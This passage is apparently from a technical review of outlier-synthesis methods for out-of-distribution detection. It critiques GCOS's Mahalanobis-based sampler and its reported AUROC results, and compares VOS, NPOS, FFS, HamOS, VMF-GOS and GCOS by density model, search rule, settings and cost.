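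The problem is worse for small datasets. If a class has no more held-out features than dimensions, those features all have the same Mahalanobis distance, so the 95th and 99th percentiles are equal. The dog dataset has only 1,394 training images for ten breeds. If GCOS holds out a tenth of them, as the numbers for coloured digits imply, each breed has about 14 held-out features. Most low-variance directions would then have an estimated variance of zero, and the search would stop very close to the class mean.

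An outlier also deviates from the class mean in only one direction, v. At a Mahalanobis distance of 12.5, it is 12.5 standard deviations from the mean along v, whereas an outlier from VOS deviates by little more than one standard deviation in each direction. But this can still be a short distance. If the standard deviation along v is 0.01, the outlier is only 0.125 from the mean, and its energy must be close to the mean's unless the last layer has very large weights.

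GCOS can also combine several low-variance directions by averaging them. The result is partly arbitrary because it depends on whether the software returns v or −v for each direction, and both describe the same principal direction.

### What changing the sampler gained

GCOS normally replaces the VOS loss with a hinge loss that requires a margin between the scores of real features and outliers. The paper gives the score as log Σ exp of the logits, without the minus sign used in the energy. As printed, the loss lowers this score for real features and raises it for outliers, which works against the energy score used at test time. The sign is probably a misprint, since the trained networks detect OOD data well.

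The next table gives AUROC in per cent for the four datasets with OOD images that closely resemble the known ones.

| ID data | VOS | GCOS, main comparison | GCOS, mean of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
| Dog breeds | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Industrial parts | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinas | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

GCOS does best on all four datasets in the main comparison, but its average over five seeds is below VOS's result on digits and dogs. On industrial parts, the five-seed average is 3.1 points higher than the main result, more than ten times the standard deviation of 0.29. The two sets of GCOS results therefore probably come from different settings. VOS has only one result per dataset, so the comparison could be off in either direction, but GCOS's gains on industrial parts and retinas are large.

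Karzanov and Detyniecki also combined the GCOS sampler with the VOS loss, which isolates the sampler's effect. AUROC was 93.21% on digits, 99.42% on dogs and 80.05% on retinas. Only the retina result differs much from that of VOS, by 9.5 points. The same swap lowered average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.77% to 88.28% and barely changed it on CIFAR-100, from 80.76% to 80.84%.

With its own loss, GCOS reaches an average AUROC of 94.3% on ImageNet-100, against 94.1% for VOS. On a ResNet-50 detector trained on PASCAL VOC, GCOS has an FPR95 of 51.28% on COCO and 60.69% on OpenImages, both worse than the 47.53% and 51.33% of VOS. Its AUROC is one point lower than that of VOS on COCO but 1.3 points higher on OpenImages. The new sampler seems to help with some kinds of near-OOD data, especially retinas, but not on the benchmarks for which Du and colleagues designed VOS.

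### Settings and cost

GCOS searches separately for each class, so its search time grows with the number of classes. On a single graphics card, the search takes 0.04 seconds per batch with 10 classes, 0.38 seconds with 100 and 3.8 seconds with 1,000. At 256 images per batch, an epoch of the full ImageNet dataset has about 5,000 batches, so the search alone would take more than five hours per epoch. In the HamOS experiments, HamOS took about as much time as VOS and NPOS, and less time than NPOS on ImageNet.

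| Method | Density model | Search rule | Space | Main sampler settings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | One Gaussian per class, shared covariance | Keep the least likely of 10,000 draws | Penultimate features | Queue length, draws, number kept | 2.43 hours of training on PASCAL VOC |
| NPOS | k-NN distance within a class | Add noise to isolated features, keep the farthest results | Penultimate features, normalised to measure distance | Queue length, k, seeds, candidates, noise variance | Slower than HamOS on ImageNet |
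| FFS | Normalizing flow for all classes | Keep the least likely draws | Box features of a detector | Flow architecture, draws, number kept, likelihood weight | 2.18 hours on the same hardware as VOS |
| HamOS | k-NN distance to two classes, with a kernel density to reject ID points | Five rounds of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from a midpoint | Unit sphere | Queue length, k, κ, δ, step size, steps, rounds, neighbouring classes | Comparable to VOS and NPOS |
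| VMF-GOS | One von Mises-Fisher distribution per class | Draw from a ring, without a search | Unit sphere | Inner and outer edge of the ring, number of outliers | One draw per outlier |
| GCOS | Class means and covariances, with measured percentiles | Binary search along low-variance directions | Penultimate features | Queue length, variance share, directions, outliers per class, two percentiles, size of the held-out set | 0.04 seconds per batch with 10 classes, 3.8 with 1,000 |
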